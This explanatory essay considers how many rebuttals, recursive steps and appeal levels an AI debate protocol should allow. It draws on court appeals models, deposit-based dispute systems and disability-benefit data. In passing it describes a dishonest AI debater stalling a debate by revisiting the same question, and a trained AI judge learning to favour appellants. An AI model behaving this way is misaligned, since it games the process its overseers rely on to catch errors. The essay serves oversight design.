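# How many rounds of appeal an AI debate or dispute protocol should allow

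## Three things that "another round" can mean

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too large or difficult for their supervisors to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or an AI model weaker than the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original version. Both systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the transcript and picks a winner. The three researchers hope that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they present this as something to test in each setting.

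Every debate or dispute protocol needs a rule about when to stop. The losing side has a reason to go on, each round takes up more of the judge's time, and a debate that stops early may leave a false claim standing. Courts and benefit tribunals have long faced this problem, and online systems in which people stake money on their answers have faced it more recently. Comparing them with AI debate is worthwhile but easy to get wrong, because writers use "round" to mean three different things.

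### A code change the judge cannot read

The running example here comes from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). An AI system, the coder, writes a large pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a program that somebody has to approve. A second AI system, the critic, looks for flaws in it. The judge is a human expert who doesn't have time to read all the code.

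The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces through the function and argues that the value is right. The critic then picks out one step of the trace, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program borrows), and claims that the library function does not behave as the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can then look up the version number to see who is right.

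Irving and colleagues argue, roughly, that one narrow fact can settle a question about thousands of lines of code. The full case for or against the pull request is a tree containing every objection, every reply to each objection, and so on. Nobody could read it all, but the two opponents choose which branch to follow, and each has an incentive to choose the branch that is best for its side. If the critic attacks the weakest point it can find and the coder's claim holds there, that is evidence about the branches nobody visited. They compare this to Go, where an amateur who could never evaluate the moves can still count the score at the end and tell which professional won. The inference is only as good as the critic's ability to find the weak point.

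### More argument, a smaller question, or another judge

Suppose the coder has presented its work, the critic has objected, and the rules permit another round. That round can be an *exchange*, in which the coder answers the objection and the same judge considers the same question ("is this pull request correct?") with more to read. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) use the word "round" this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In their shorter protocol, one AI writes a solution to a mathematics problem and another writes a critique. The longer protocol adds a rebuttal, and a single judge model sees all three texts before it decides. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also distinguish opening speeches from rebuttals, but in each round both debaters write at once, without seeing what the other is writing. The instructions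 to debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) specify "3 rounds of arguments" before a judge decides, and these are also exchanges.

In the code-review story, the question also narrowed, from the pull request to one function, then to one library call, then to a version number. The number of such steps, here three, is the *recursion depth*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a decomposition of width *q* and depth *d* as one that breaks a claim into *q* smaller claims, breaks each of those into *q* smaller ones, and continues for *d* levels, which can leave as many as *q*^*d* pieces at the bottom. With *q* = 10 and *d* = 4 that is 10,000 pieces, but a debate that follows one branch makes only four choices. Their standard case is a long computation. One debater states the result, and the dispute moves to either the first or second half of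 the computation, then to half of that half, and so on. After about 20 halvings, a computation of a million steps is down to a single step that the judge can check. When they write of "*d* rounds", they are counting levels of this kind.

A team at OpenAI moved from exchanges to steps down during one project. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes work from 2019 in which people played the debaters and argued over physics puzzles. The team began with free-text debate and later adopted stricter rules. Under these, each side supports its position with two to four short claims and may object to the other side's claims. The side that made the claim either concedes the objection or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the only subject of the next round, and the number of remaining rounds falls by one. When no rounds or no challenged objections remain, the judge decides,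 based mostly on the final round, and whoever wins that round wins the entire debate. Under rules like these, a coder that loses on the library version loses the whole dispute over the pull request.

Suppose the judge looks up the version, misreads it, and finds for the coder. The critic then takes the decided dispute to three other judges. This is a *level of appeal*. It changes who decides, and doesn't require new arguments or a narrower question. None of the debate protocols above includes one. Kenton and colleagues average eight separate votes from their judge model, but this isn't an appeal, because all eight votes come from one model reading one transcript, and there is no earlier decision to challenge.

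The three kinds of round address different problems, so it matters which one a piece of evidence concerns. A further exchange may give the judge a relevant fact they lack. A smaller question helps a judge who has every fact but far too many of them. An appeal is for when the judge had a manageable question and the right materials but still got it wrong.

Debate theory deals almost entirely with the first two problems. Irving and colleagues prove results about the number of alternating statements, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues about the depth of the decomposition. Both treat the judge as a fixed procedure that returns one definite verdict on the small claim that finally reaches it, and they take that verdict as the truth. Under this assumption, a second hearing is pointless because it would only repeat a correct verdict. Designers therefore can't use these theorems to decide how many levels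 of appeal to allow, and have to look instead at institutions whose judges make mistakes.

### What a court hierarchy is

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, describes an appeal as a procedure by which a litigant disappointed with one tribunal's decision can ask a higher tribunal in the court hierarchy to reconsider it. His account also gives a reason to let the loser start the appeal, because doing so makes use of the information litigants have about whether a decision was mistaken.

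The federal courts of the United States have three levels. The 94 district courts hold trials. Above them are 13 courts of appeals, 12 for regions and one for specialised subjects such as patents, where three judges usually hear a case together. The Supreme Court is at the top. A party that loses at trial is normally entitled to appeal to the next level, according to *Appeals*, on the judiciary's website, U.S. Courts. The courts of appeals handle more than 50,000 cases a year. U.S. Courts reports that losing parties take ten percent or fewer of those decisions to the Supreme Court, which hears oral argument in fewer than 100.

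A "fresh hearing" has new judges but usually no new evidence. American appeals courts do not retry cases, call witnesses or take new evidence. They decide whether the proceedings were fair and whether the trial court applied the law correctly. American patent law offers both kinds of hearing. Jones Day's commentary *U.S. Supreme Court* (2019) explains that an inventor whose application the patent office has finally refused may appeal on a closed written record, or may start a new civil action and bring new evidence, but must then pay all the expenses of the proceedings. In a code-review protocol, the three new judges could likewise read the old transcript, or let the coder and the critic argue again and run new tests.

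Courts therefore provide evidence mainly about levels of appeal, and even court appeals fit that definition only loosely. An appeal brings new judges, but they often consider a narrower question, because they review possible errors rather than the whole case. An appeal also includes its own exchanges, through written briefs and, in many cases, about 15 minutes of oral argument per side. The success rate of appeals is not direct evidence about whether an AI judge benefits from a second rebuttal.

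### What each side stands to lose

For a litigant, the stakes include the cost of the dispute itself. Under the *American rule*, each side pays its own lawyers, win or lose, unless a statute or contract provides otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *To Fee or Not to Fee*, a briefing for members of Congress, calls this a "bedrock principle" of American law. In England, under procedural rules published by the Ministry of Justice, the loser generally pays the winner's costs, though the court may order otherwise and will not allow unreasonable amounts. Any rule that makes one side pay some of the other side's costs is called *fee shifting*.

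During training, an AI debater receives a *reward*, a number that the training procedure assigns to each attempt. The procedure then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely and poorly rewarded behaviour less likely. In the protocol of Kenton and colleagues, the reward comes from the judge's eight votes. If six of them favour the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One side always gets *r* and the other 1 − *r*, so each can gain only at the other's expense. A single model plays both parts, and the training improves it in both.

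Splitting the reward differs from the English rule because it settles who benefits from the verdict but not who provides the computation and the judge's time needed to reach it. By default the developer provides both, however long the debate runs. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a way to make the debaters give something up for a longer debate, called recursion payments. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If one would, it gives up those points and chooses which claim to examine next. If both would, the protocol picks one of them at random. Without this deduction, the paper explains, a dishonest debater could return to the same question every time it had control, and the debate might never reach a claim that the judge could understand. The debater loses the points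 whether or not it goes on to win, so the deduction resembles a filing fee more than an order to pay the other side's costs.

### Disputes that run on deposits

A *deposit*, or bond, is money or reward that a challenger puts at risk and forfeits if the challenge fails. Several systems on Ethereum, a public ledger that runs programs without a central operator, settle disagreements largely through deposits. Reality.eth's *White paper* describes one of the simplest. Somebody posts a question, and anybody may answer it by making a deposit. Anybody else may then replace that answer with a different one by depositing at least twice as much. Each new answer restarts a clock, and if the clock runs out, the latest answer stands. Suppose Alice deposits 1 on answer A, Bob deposits 2 on answer B, and Alice then deposits 4 on A. If nobody goes higher, Alice gets back her 5 and receives Bob's 2, along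 with any bounty the asker offered.

At any point before time runs out, someone can pay an outside arbitrator, such as Kleros, whose juries grow with each appeal, to make a final decision. The doubling that comes before this is hard to place among the three senses of "round". Nobody has to give an argument and no judge has decided anything yet, so the process is closer to an auction than to a series of appeals, and the first real hearing comes at the end.

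Arbitrum, a network that does its computing elsewhere and records the results on Ethereum, combines deposits with steps down. When two parties publish different results for a long computation, they keep splitting it until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single step. Ethereum then checks that step, though it could not have repeated the whole computation. The documentation compares this to finding where two metre sticks differ by looking first at the centimetres, then at the millimetres. This is very nearly the halving procedure from debate theory, but each side must post deposits to take part. Without them, a malicious party could make unfounded claims at almost no cost while honest parties did the work of answering them.

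### Three decisions for a designer

In a code-review debate, a limit of "at most three rounds" is ambiguous, because a round could be a rebuttal, a step down to a narrower claim, or an appeal. The designer can set a separate limit for each. For example, the rules might allow one rebuttal, four steps down and one appeal to a panel of three.

Someone must also pay for each continuation. The developer could pay for everything, each debater could pay for its own moves, the loser could pay for both sides, or the challenger could put down a deposit and get it back if it wins. These arrangements also differ in when payment is due, which matters to an honest challenger with little to spend.

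A *frivolous challenge* is one whose maker knows, or could easily know, that it has almost no chance on the merits. A critic makes one if it objects to a function after running it and seeing it work, but not if it has good reason to suspect a version mismatch and turns out to be wrong. Charging the loser is one way to discourage frivolous challenges, but a critic that had good reason to object and lost pays the same amount. A designer can also require permission before a challenge goes ahead, or cap the number of challenges each side may bring.

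## When another hearing removes more errors than it adds

Appeal judges can be wrong too, so they will correct some wrong decisions and overturn some right ones. Whether the extra level reduces errors overall depends as much on which decisions reach these judges as on how accurate they are.

### Letting the loser choose what to review

Suppose a developer has the budget to review a quarter of its judge's decisions. If it picks them at random, they will be wrong about as often as the rest. The losing parties can pick better because they have inside knowledge, which Shavell's 1995 article relies on. A coder that ran the disputed function, for example, knows what it returned and can tell if the judge got that wrong. If losers appeal mainly when the judge was wrong, most of the second hearings will review wrong decisions. Shavell also sees this as a reason why appeals may be better value than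 improved trials, since society would have to pay for better trials in every case but for appeals in only some.

The argument works only if losers with no real grievance don't appeal. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) gives the condition as *Rc* > *c* > *Rn*, where *Rc* is a loser's expected gain from appealing a mistaken decision, *Rn* is the expected gain from appealing a correct one, and *c* is the cost of an appeal. Losers then appeal all the mistaken decisions and none of the correct ones. Suppose 100 is at stake, and the appeals judge reverses 80% of wrong decisions and 20% of right ones. An appeal is then worth 80 to a loser whom the first judge wronged and 20 to any other loser, so any cost between those figures separates the two groups. If an appeal costs only 10, every loser appeals, and the court can add a fee of 30 to deter those who were judged correctly. If it costs 90,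 nobody appeals, and a subsidy of 30 makes an appeal worthwhile only for those who were wronged.

The gap between 20 and 80 exists only because the appeals judge can tell right decisions from wrong ones. It narrows as the judge gets worse and disappears if the judge decides at random. A single fee also works poorly when stakes vary, because someone with 1,000 at stake can expect 200 from appealing a correct decision and will readily pay 40 to do so. Shavell extends his main model to cover differences among litigants and litigants who aren't sure whether the court erred.

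### Schwartz's objections

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, objected that Shavell lets losers decide whether to appeal but takes as given which cases come to trial. That assumption understates what better trials can do, and so overstates the value of appeals. If trials were more accurate, people with bad claims would presumably bring fewer of them, so the extra spending per trial would apply to fewer trials. Shavell answered that even if only people with good claims sued, trial courts could still get the amount of damages or the severity of a punishment wrong. Appeals could correct those errors, but this doesn't show that they are cheaper than better trials. The objection has less force in AI debate because the developer usually decides which answers to debate, but the developer still has to compare the cost of an appeal with the cost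 of a better first hearing.

Schwartz thought another problem was fatal. If only the victims of error appeal, an appeals judge who understands this doesn't need to look at the evidence and should reverse every time. But once judges reverse every time, every loser has a reason to appeal, and appeals no longer separate wrong decisions from right ones. Shavell had foreseen this and proposed that the rules of procedure forbid judges to infer error from the fact of an appeal. Schwartz replied that a judge who wanted the right result would have no reason to obey such a rule when deciding an appeal. In his rejoinder, Shavell reported that the teachers of civil procedure he asked agreed it would be unseemly, and perhaps grounds for reversal, for an appeals judge to cite the fact of the appeal as a reason for the judgment.

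This concerns only what judges may write down, and a judge could still be swayed without writing it. The designer of an AI protocol can do better by hiding the first verdict and which side appealed from the new judge. A judge that doesn't know who lost can't lean towards reversal. If the protocol reveals who appealed and the developer trains the judge on appealed disputes, the judge will probably learn to favour the appellant, because the appellant is usually right in that sample.

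### Why a rightful loser might not begin

Cameron and Kornhauser (2005), in *Decision Rules in a Judicial Hierarchy*, let appeals judges draw the inference that worried Schwartz and found that the sorting can still work. They first summarise a simple model in which a defendant is either liable or not. Each court that hears the case either discovers the truth, with a probability *π* that measures the court's quality, or learns nothing. A defendant held liable by the final ruling pays damages *d*, and each appeal costs the appellant *c*. After the trial, both parties know who ought to win, even if the judge doesn't, and all the judges want the final result to be right.

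Suppose there is one level of appeal and only wronged losers use it. An appeals judge who learns nothing will then reverse. A rightful loser, meaning one who ought to have lost, can try to exploit this by appealing in the hope that the court fails to find the truth. If the court finds the truth with probability *π*, the appeal brings in damages *d* with probability 1 − *π* and costs *c*, so it isn't worth making if *π* > 1 − *c*/*d*. With damages of 100 and a cost of 10, the court has to find the truth more than 90% of the time to deter these appeals. If it falls short, some rightful losers appeal and win, so errors remain.

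With another level of appeal, a rightful loser who wins the first appeal faces an opponent who knows the win was improper and will take the case to the top court. That court reverses the win whether it finds the truth or learns nothing, so the rightful loser would spend *c* and still lose, and has no reason to appeal in the first place. Each side's readiness to appeal therefore deters the other's bad appeals, even if the middle court is very poor at finding the truth. The top court must still meet the same standard as before, or rightful losers would gamble there instead, but Cameron and Kornhauser argue that it easily can. In their equilibrium it receives no cases, so it could devote a great deal of resources to any that did arrive.

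Cameron and Kornhauser (2006) conclude in *Appeals Mechanisms, Litigant Selection, and the Structure of Judicial Hierarchies* that when litigants select cases perfectly, the best hierarchy for correcting errors has exactly three tiers, a trial and two levels of appeal, because no errors remain after the second appeal.

A designer might copy this by keeping a very accurate and very expensive final reviewer, such as a group of engineers with a week to spend, and expecting to almost never use it. But a litigant can read the rules and work out that a bad appeal will fail, whereas an AI debater trained by reward learns from hearings that take place. If the final reviewer never sits, the training contains no example of a bad appeal failing there, so the developer would have to stage some. The standard 1 − *c*/*d* is also demanding when appeals are cheap. If *c* is 1 rather than 10, the top court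 must find the truth 99% of the time.

*Decision Rules* then drops the assumption that both sides know who should win. The defendant still knows, but the plaintiff may not, and so may not know which rulings to appeal. Errors can still fall to zero, but only if at least one of the lower courts rules against the defendant whenever it finds no decisive evidence, even if it thinks the defendant is more likely to be in the right. Defendants who aren't liable will then appeal and those who are won't, so the choice to appeal reveals whether a defendant is liable.

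Suppose there are 1,000 disputes, the defendant is right in 500 of them, and the trial court and the middle court each discover the truth 60% of the time. Both use the odd rule. The trial court wrongly rules against 200 defendants, who all appeal. The middle court clears 120 of them and rules against the other 80, who appeal again and are cleared by the top court. The quality of the lower courts now matters because it determines how many appeals the top court has to decide. Cameron and Kornhauser remark that even here a fourth tier "appears unnecessary". In code review, the rule would be to reject a pull request whenever the judge finds nothing decisive either way, and to rely on the coder to appeal if it knows its code works, which doesn't help if the coder doesn't know either.

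Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, showed that these results require either equally well-informed litigants or judges who don't mind being overruled. Hübert drops both conditions. In his model, a losing litigant has to put effort into finding a mistake to show the appeals court, and litigants differ in their resources. A trial judge who dislikes reversal then leans towards the side with more resources, because a ruling against that side invites a stronger appeal. This biases the rulings even though the judge has no prejudice. Unequal resources are common. Among federal civil cases filed in the United States in 2016, about 25% had a plaintiff without a lawyer and about 3% had a defendant without one.

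Friehe and Wohlschlegel (2019), in *Rent Seeking and Bias in Appeals Systems*, find a similar imbalance when they examine the parties' effort. The possibility of appeal raises the favourite's chance of winning, because the favourite has more reason than the underdog to work hard at the first hearing. Debates between two copies of one model avoid some of this imbalance, but it returns if one side gets more computing time or has an easier position to argue.

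### A break-even rule

The zero-error results apply to ideal litigants. In practice, some losers accept wrong decisions and others appeal correct ones. The 2006 chapter also models this situation. In its model, the case for another tier depends on how often losers appeal wrong decisions and how often the appeal corrects or introduces errors. The rule below is a much simpler version, worked out for illustration. Neither the rule nor the example comes from the chapter.

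Suppose losers appeal *n* decisions, a share *w* of which are wrong. The reviewer reaches the right result with probability *q*, whether the first decision was right or wrong. Then the reviewer corrects *nwq* errors and creates *n*(1 − *w*)(1 − *q*) new ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives

errors removed = *n*(*w* + *q* − 1).

Review reduces errors only if *w* + *q* is greater than 1, where *w* is the share of appealed decisions that are wrong and *q* is the share of appeals the reviewer decides correctly. For example, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time reduces errors if more than 20% of the appealed decisions are wrong, and adds errors if fewer are.

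If 200 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and losers appeal 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, the reviewer hears 160 wrong decisions and 80 right ones. Two-thirds of the appealed decisions are wrong. With *q* = 0.8, the reviewer corrects 128 of the 160 wrong decisions and wrongly reverses 16 of the 80 right ones. If the losers of these 240 hearings can appeal again, and do so at the same rates, the next level hears 58 disputes and the one after that hears 14.

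| Level of appeal | Hearings | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| First | 240 | 128 | 16 | 88 |
| Second | 58 | 31 | 4 | 61 |
| Third | 14 | 7 | 1 | 55 |

The reviewers in this example get 80% of decisions right, the same as the first judge, so the whole improvement comes from which decisions losers appeal. In general, a reviewer as accurate as the first judge will reduce errors whenever losers appeal wrong decisions at a higher rate than right ones.

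If losers appeal 80% of the right decisions too, the benefit disappears. The first level then reviews 800 decisions, 160 wrong and 640 right. The reviewer corrects 128 errors and creates 128, so the total number of errors stays the same. One would expect equal appeal rates for right and wrong decisions if appealing had no downside for losers, or if they had no idea whether the judge was right.

The later levels in the table remove fewer errors because few disputes reach them. The average hearing still removes a little under half an error at every level. An unlimited number of levels would still leave about 53 errors, and 40 of these are wrong first decisions that nobody appealed, so more levels can't correct them. If 20 more of the parties who wrongly lost appealed at the first level, the reviewer would correct 16 more errors, more than twice the net gain from the third level.

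We can use the same figures to roughly answer Schwartz's question about better first hearings. If all hearings cost the same, the first level of appeal adds 24% to the cost of the system and cuts the error rate from 20% to 8.8%. Spending 24% more on each first hearing instead would do better only if it raised the first judge's accuracy from 80% to above 91%. It might for some judges. For example, a human expert who has an hour for each pull request may improve a lot with another 15 minutes. A developer can measure this before building an appeals process.

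### When the surviving disputes are harder

The table assumes reviewers at every level are right 80% of the time. That is probably too generous, because easy disputes tend not to be appealed. In another model in their 2006 chapter, Cameron and Kornhauser find that litigants appeal only the hard cases, and that the quality of the court affects how often they appeal.

If the reviewers at the second level are right only 60% of the time, the 58 hearings there reduce the errors from 88 to 73 instead of 61. In hard disputes, the losers may also be unable to tell a right decision from a wrong one. If they appeal 80% of both, the share of wrong decisions among second appeals falls to 20%, *w* + *q* falls to 0.8, and the second level increases the errors from 88 to 126, so it would be better to stop after one level. One way to keep such disputes out is a permission stage, which Shavell (2010) favours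 in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* for appeals with middling chances of success.

A dispute can also mislead both judges in the same way. If a library's documentation is wrong or unclear, the reviewer may read it and repeat the first judge's mistake. The single number *q* doesn't capture this, since the reviewer could uphold 80% of the right decisions but correct only 30% of the wrong ones. At the first level, such a reviewer would correct 48 errors and create 16, leaving 168 errors rather than 88. Two AI judges built from the same model and reading the same transcript are especially likely to share mistakes. A designer therefore needs to know how often the reviewer corrects the first judge's errors, as well as its overall accuracy.

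### How the prospect of appeal changes the first decision

All these sums hold the first judge's error rate at 20%. A human judge who knows that somebody may appeal might decide differently.

*The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) describes appeals as "monitoring from below by an informed party" and considers an adjudicator whose preferences differ from society's. Suppose the correct award is 100, an appeal costs each side 10, and the appeals court always sets the award at 100. An adjudicator who would like to award 150 knows that the paying party will appeal anything above 110, so the adjudicator awards 110. Nobody appeals, and the threat of appeal has removed most of the bias without an extra hearing. Random checks could have the same effect on the adjudicator, but only if somebody carries them out.

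No appeals occur in this model because the adjudicator can predict them perfectly. When Shavell assumes instead that the adjudicator is uncertain about what an appeal costs the parties, some appeals occur, and they can cost more than they are worth. The adjudicator's dislike of reversal now matters too, and a stronger dislike brings the decision closer to the correct one.

Appeals also discipline adjudicators less when only one side can appeal. In disability benefits cases, for example, only the claimant can appeal, so the adjudicator has no reason to fear being too generous. A protocol that let only the coder appeal would have the same gap, because nobody could challenge a judge who approved faulty code.

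In Shavell's extension to several levels of appeal, the first decision can differ from the one the top court wants by as much as the sum of the costs of appeal at all levels. Suppose there are three levels of appeal, each costing 10, and the top court wants an award of 100 while every court below it would prefer 150. The court just below the top can award 110 without provoking an appeal, the court below that can award 120, and the first adjudicator can award 130. If the top court heard appeals from the first adjudicator directly, the limit would be 110. Adding levels between the first judge and a reliable final one can therefore let the first judge stray further from the decision the final one wants. This happens only if the judges in between share the first judge's bias, since a middle court that also wanted 100 would not raise the limit.

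In the basic 2006 model, cheaper appeals are always better, and a full subsidy brings the award to exactly 100. The appeals court in this model never errs, so nobody gains by appealing a correct decision. The model therefore doesn't need a fee to keep bad appeals out, whereas the 1995 argument may need one.

### Judges who work less because somebody will check

Shavell's adjudicator wants a particular result, whereas Chopard, Fain and Roussey (2018), in *Does the Appeals Process Reduce the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, study how hard a judge will work and find that appeals can reduce the judge's effort. In their 2014 working paper, *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, a judge suffers a loss *L* if the final result is wrong, and a loss *z* of reputation if a higher court reverses the decision. Without appeals, the judge's loss from a mistake is *L*. With appeals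 that correct mistakes with probability *q*, the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*L* + *qz*. If *L* is 10, *z* is 4 and *q* is 0.8, appeals reduce the expected loss from 10 to 5.2, so the judge has less reason to be careful. If *z* is 20, they raise it to 18. Appeals therefore make judges more careful if they worry mostly about their reputation, but judges who care mostly about the right result can leave the correction to a higher court.

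Less effort at the first hearing doesn't necessarily mean more errors at the end, because the appeal still corrects some of them. Chopard and colleagues find that accuracy may suffer when three conditions hold: the judge cares more about errors than about reputation, few potential offenders stand to gain much from crime, and extra effort does more to prevent wrongful acquittals than wrongful convictions. The last two conditions belong to criminal courts, where trial accuracy affects how many people offend, and they have no clear counterpart in a debate about code.

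The example of the 1,000 decisions suggests that the first judge's effort would have to fall a long way before allowing an appeal increased errors. With the same appeal rates and the same reviewer, the first level of appeal leaves fewer than 200 errors unless the first judge's mistakes rise from 200 to about 530, which is worse than flipping a coin. If the mistakes rise to 300, the appeal leaves 122 errors. That is more than the 88 left when the judge makes 200 mistakes, but still far fewer than the 200 left with no appeal. The risk that judges will make less effort is a serious objection mainly where appeals are already poor at picking out the wrong decisions.

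Feess and Sarel (2018), in *Judicial Effort and the Appeals System*, argue that the earlier results of Chopard and colleagues depend on an unstated assumption that the appeals court's accuracy is fixed. If the appeals court relies on facts that the trial judge gathered, careful work at trial also makes the appeal more accurate, which gives the judge a reason to keep working. The 2015 draft, *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, suggests that this applies more to common-law countries, where appeals courts mostly work from the trial record, than to civil-law countries, where they reconsider the whole case.

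The draft also describes the planned experiment. Students in the role of judge decided whether to punish another participant, who might have taken money meant for a charity. They could pay 400 of their 1,200 tokens to raise their chance of a correct decision from 50% to 70%. In some conditions the case went to a computerised appeal half of the time. For one group the appeal was right 70% of the time whether or not the judge had paid, and for the other its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% if the judge had paid.

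Without an appeal, paying raises the judge's accuracy by 20 percentage points. With the fixed appeal, paying raises final accuracy by only 10 points, from 60% to 70%. With the appeal that depends on the judge's work, paying again raises final accuracy by 20 points, from 60% to 80%. In a further condition, the judge lost 500 tokens when its decision was reversed.

The published results went in the direction the theory predicts. Judges put in more effort when they were fined for being reversed, and when the accuracy of the appeal depended on their work. Concern for others also increased effort. The response to the fine is hard to explain by money alone, because on the draft's figures, paying 400 tokens would reduce the expected fine by only 20 in one group and 40 in the other. The participants may have disliked being reversed, as real judges do.

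*Do Judges React to the Probability of Appellate Review?* (Berlemann and Christmann, 2016) uses case records from a German trial court to examine whether first judges respond to the prospect of review. Easily observed features of a case predicted whether somebody would appeal, and judges tended to put in less effort when an appeal was unlikely, even after allowing for the complexity of the case. The threat of appeal works, but it also draws effort away from cases in which the losing side is unlikely to appeal.

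In a laboratory game in *Scrutinizing Punishment Institutions* (Lewisch, Ottone and Ponzano, 2025), participants could pay to punish a thief. They punished more often when a second person could overrule them, at a cost to both. Everyone knew who had stolen, so this is evidence that review changes decisions, not that it makes them more accurate. Requiring the first person to give reasons also increased punishment, but combining the two measures did not increase it further. Some participants seem to have used their reasons to persuade the reviewer to uphold a decision not to punish.

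### A frozen judge

A frozen AI judge, meaning a model whose parameters no longer change, has no reputation to protect and no leisure to gain, so it processes a transcript the same way whether or not a panel may later reconsider the verdict. Telling it that its verdict may be reviewed could change its answers, but that effect comes from the wording of the instructions, which a developer can test, and doesn't depend on whether the appeal really exists. For a frozen judge, the case for another level of appeal therefore rests only on correcting errors, and *w* + *q* is the right thing to measure. Debaters that are still being trained, however, can learn to argue differently at the first hearing because an appeal may follow.

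A developer could restore the judge's incentive by continuing to train it with a lower reward for each reversal. According to Shavell's 2006 article, adjudicators who are unsure what an appeals court will do move towards the decision they expect from it, which helps only so far as the appeals court is right. A trained judge would likewise learn to predict its reviewers' decisions, including their mistakes. In the example of 1,000 decisions, the first level of appeal reverses 128 of the 200 wrong decisions and 16 of the 800 right ones, so training on reversals would also penalise the judge for 16 correct decisions and treat the 72 mistakes that were not reversed as successes.

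## What tribunals and courts show about adding or removing a level

It is hard to tell what a level of appeal achieves unless a system adds or removes one. The United States has done both with disability benefits. In 1999 the Social Security Administration (SSA), the federal agency that runs them, removed the first level of appeal in ten states and kept it everywhere else. It later restored the level, starting with five states in January 2019 and finishing with Alaska in March 2020.

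### Four chances to appeal

A claim first goes to an office run by the claimant's state. An examiner there reads the medical records, usually with a doctor or psychologist, and decides whether the claimant is too disabled to work. Claimants who lose can ask for *reconsideration*, in which a different examiner in the same office reads the file and anything the claimant has added. If they lose again, they can have a hearing before an administrative law judge, who can question them directly and call medical experts. Further appeals go to SSA's Appeals Council and then to the federal courts.

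Morton's *Examining Changes to Social Security's Disability Appeals Process* (2018) gave Congress these figures for the stages inside the agency. The costs are for fiscal year 2012, and the other figures are for 2017.

| Stage | Decisions | Average days | Claims allowed | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 2,485,100 | 111 | 34% | $1,036 |
| Reconsideration | 595,588 | 101 | 13% | $666 |
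| Hearing before a judge | 685,657 | 605 | 47% | $2,771 |
| Appeals Council | 160,776 | – | 1% | $1,181 |

In Social Security disability cases, the share of successful appeals jumps at the hearing, the first time most claimants meet the person deciding their case. We might expect that share to fall from level to level if each level simply caught some of the errors that the last one missed. The Appeals Council almost never grants a claim itself, though Dubin reports in *Social Security Disability Adjudicative Reform* that it sends 14% of cases back for another decision. We can therefore learn little about how many errors a system corrects by counting its levels.

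Reconsideration began in 1940, before disability benefits existed, as an optional step for disputes over things like earnings records and marital status, so it suited disability claims poorly from the start. SSA made it compulsory in 1959, after disability claims had sharply increased appeals, because hearings cost much more. Morton explains that it can reduce the number of hearings by granting some claims early, and that it may also persuade some losing claimants that they have had a proper review. Britain has also made reconsideration compulsory before an appeal to its benefit tribunals, to reduce demand for hearings, and the Social Security Advisory Committee's *Decision making and mandatory reconsideration* notes doubts about how well this has worked.

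### What a second reader changes

The most detailed account of this level is the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Reconsideration Level of Appeal* (2020). In 2015, reconsideration examiners allowed 84,866 claims and denied 616,917, so about 12% of claimants won. The auditors randomly sampled 100 winners and looked for the main reason each had won.

New medical evidence changed the result in 63 cases. Nine winners had moved into an older age category, where the rules make it easier to qualify. One man in Illinois lost at 54 and won at 55, because the examiner no longer thought he could adjust to other work. In eight cases the condition had by then lasted twelve months, as the law requires, or looked likely to. Five people had originally lost for not supplying enough information, and two had already won and were only disputing the date when their disability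 began. In the remaining 13 cases, the second examiner took a different view of the same evidence the first one had.

Those 13 cases represent about 11,000 of the roughly 702,000 people who went through reconsideration, or 1.6%, so a new examiner reading the same evidence under the same rules hardly ever changed the result. The sample is small, but even the top of the auditors' 90% range (about 6,700 to 16,900 people) is only 2.4%.

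In the sample, most of the benefit of reconsideration came from new information and the passage of time. In the terms used for debates, reconsideration combines a level of appeal with a further exchange, and most of the benefit came from the exchange. The low success rate of reconsideration doesn't prove critics' claim that it is a rubber stamp, because a careful reviewer would also uphold most decisions if most of them were right. The much higher success rate before judges doesn't prove it either, because judges often see evidence that no examiner had.

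If the critic in a code-review protocol loses and a second judge of the same kind reads the same transcript, the benefits record gives little reason to expect a different verdict. Letting the critic run another test before the second hearing looks more promising, but it doesn't guarantee a different result. Of 100 sampled claimants who lost at reconsideration, 78 had sent in new medical evidence. They may have lost partly because they didn't know what to send. Dubin points out that SSA doesn't tell claimants which specific evidence was missing or how to supply it. A debate protocol could give the critic this kind of guidance with little extra work by having the judge name the claim it found unsupported.

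### The people who went on, and the people who stopped

The SSA Office of the Inspector General also followed a random sample of 100 people who lost at reconsideration in 2015. By January 2020, 86 of them had appealed to a judge, filed a new claim or done both. Of these, 47 had won, 20 had lost, 8 were still waiting and 11 had their cases dismissed. The auditors estimated from this sample that 530,500 people nationwide had appealed or filed a new claim, and that 290,000 of them, or 55%, later won.

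SSA objected that the sample was small and that counting new claims alongside appeals was confusing. In its own data, which followed everyone who first applied in 2015, the success rate before judges was about 47%. The auditors' sample gives a similar rate when new claims are left out. Of the 74 people in it who appealed to a judge, 37 (50%) won that way. The other ten winners got their benefits through a new claim.

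The 55% figure does not measure the share of reconsideration decisions that were wrong, so it can't be used as *w* in the *w* + *q* rule. The later decision often concerned a different file, and the claimant was older by then and perhaps sicker. One man in Arizona lost at reconsideration in January 2015 and won in June 2017, and the judge relied on medical evidence that the examiners never had the chance to see. The examiners' decisions may have been reasonable given the evidence they had.

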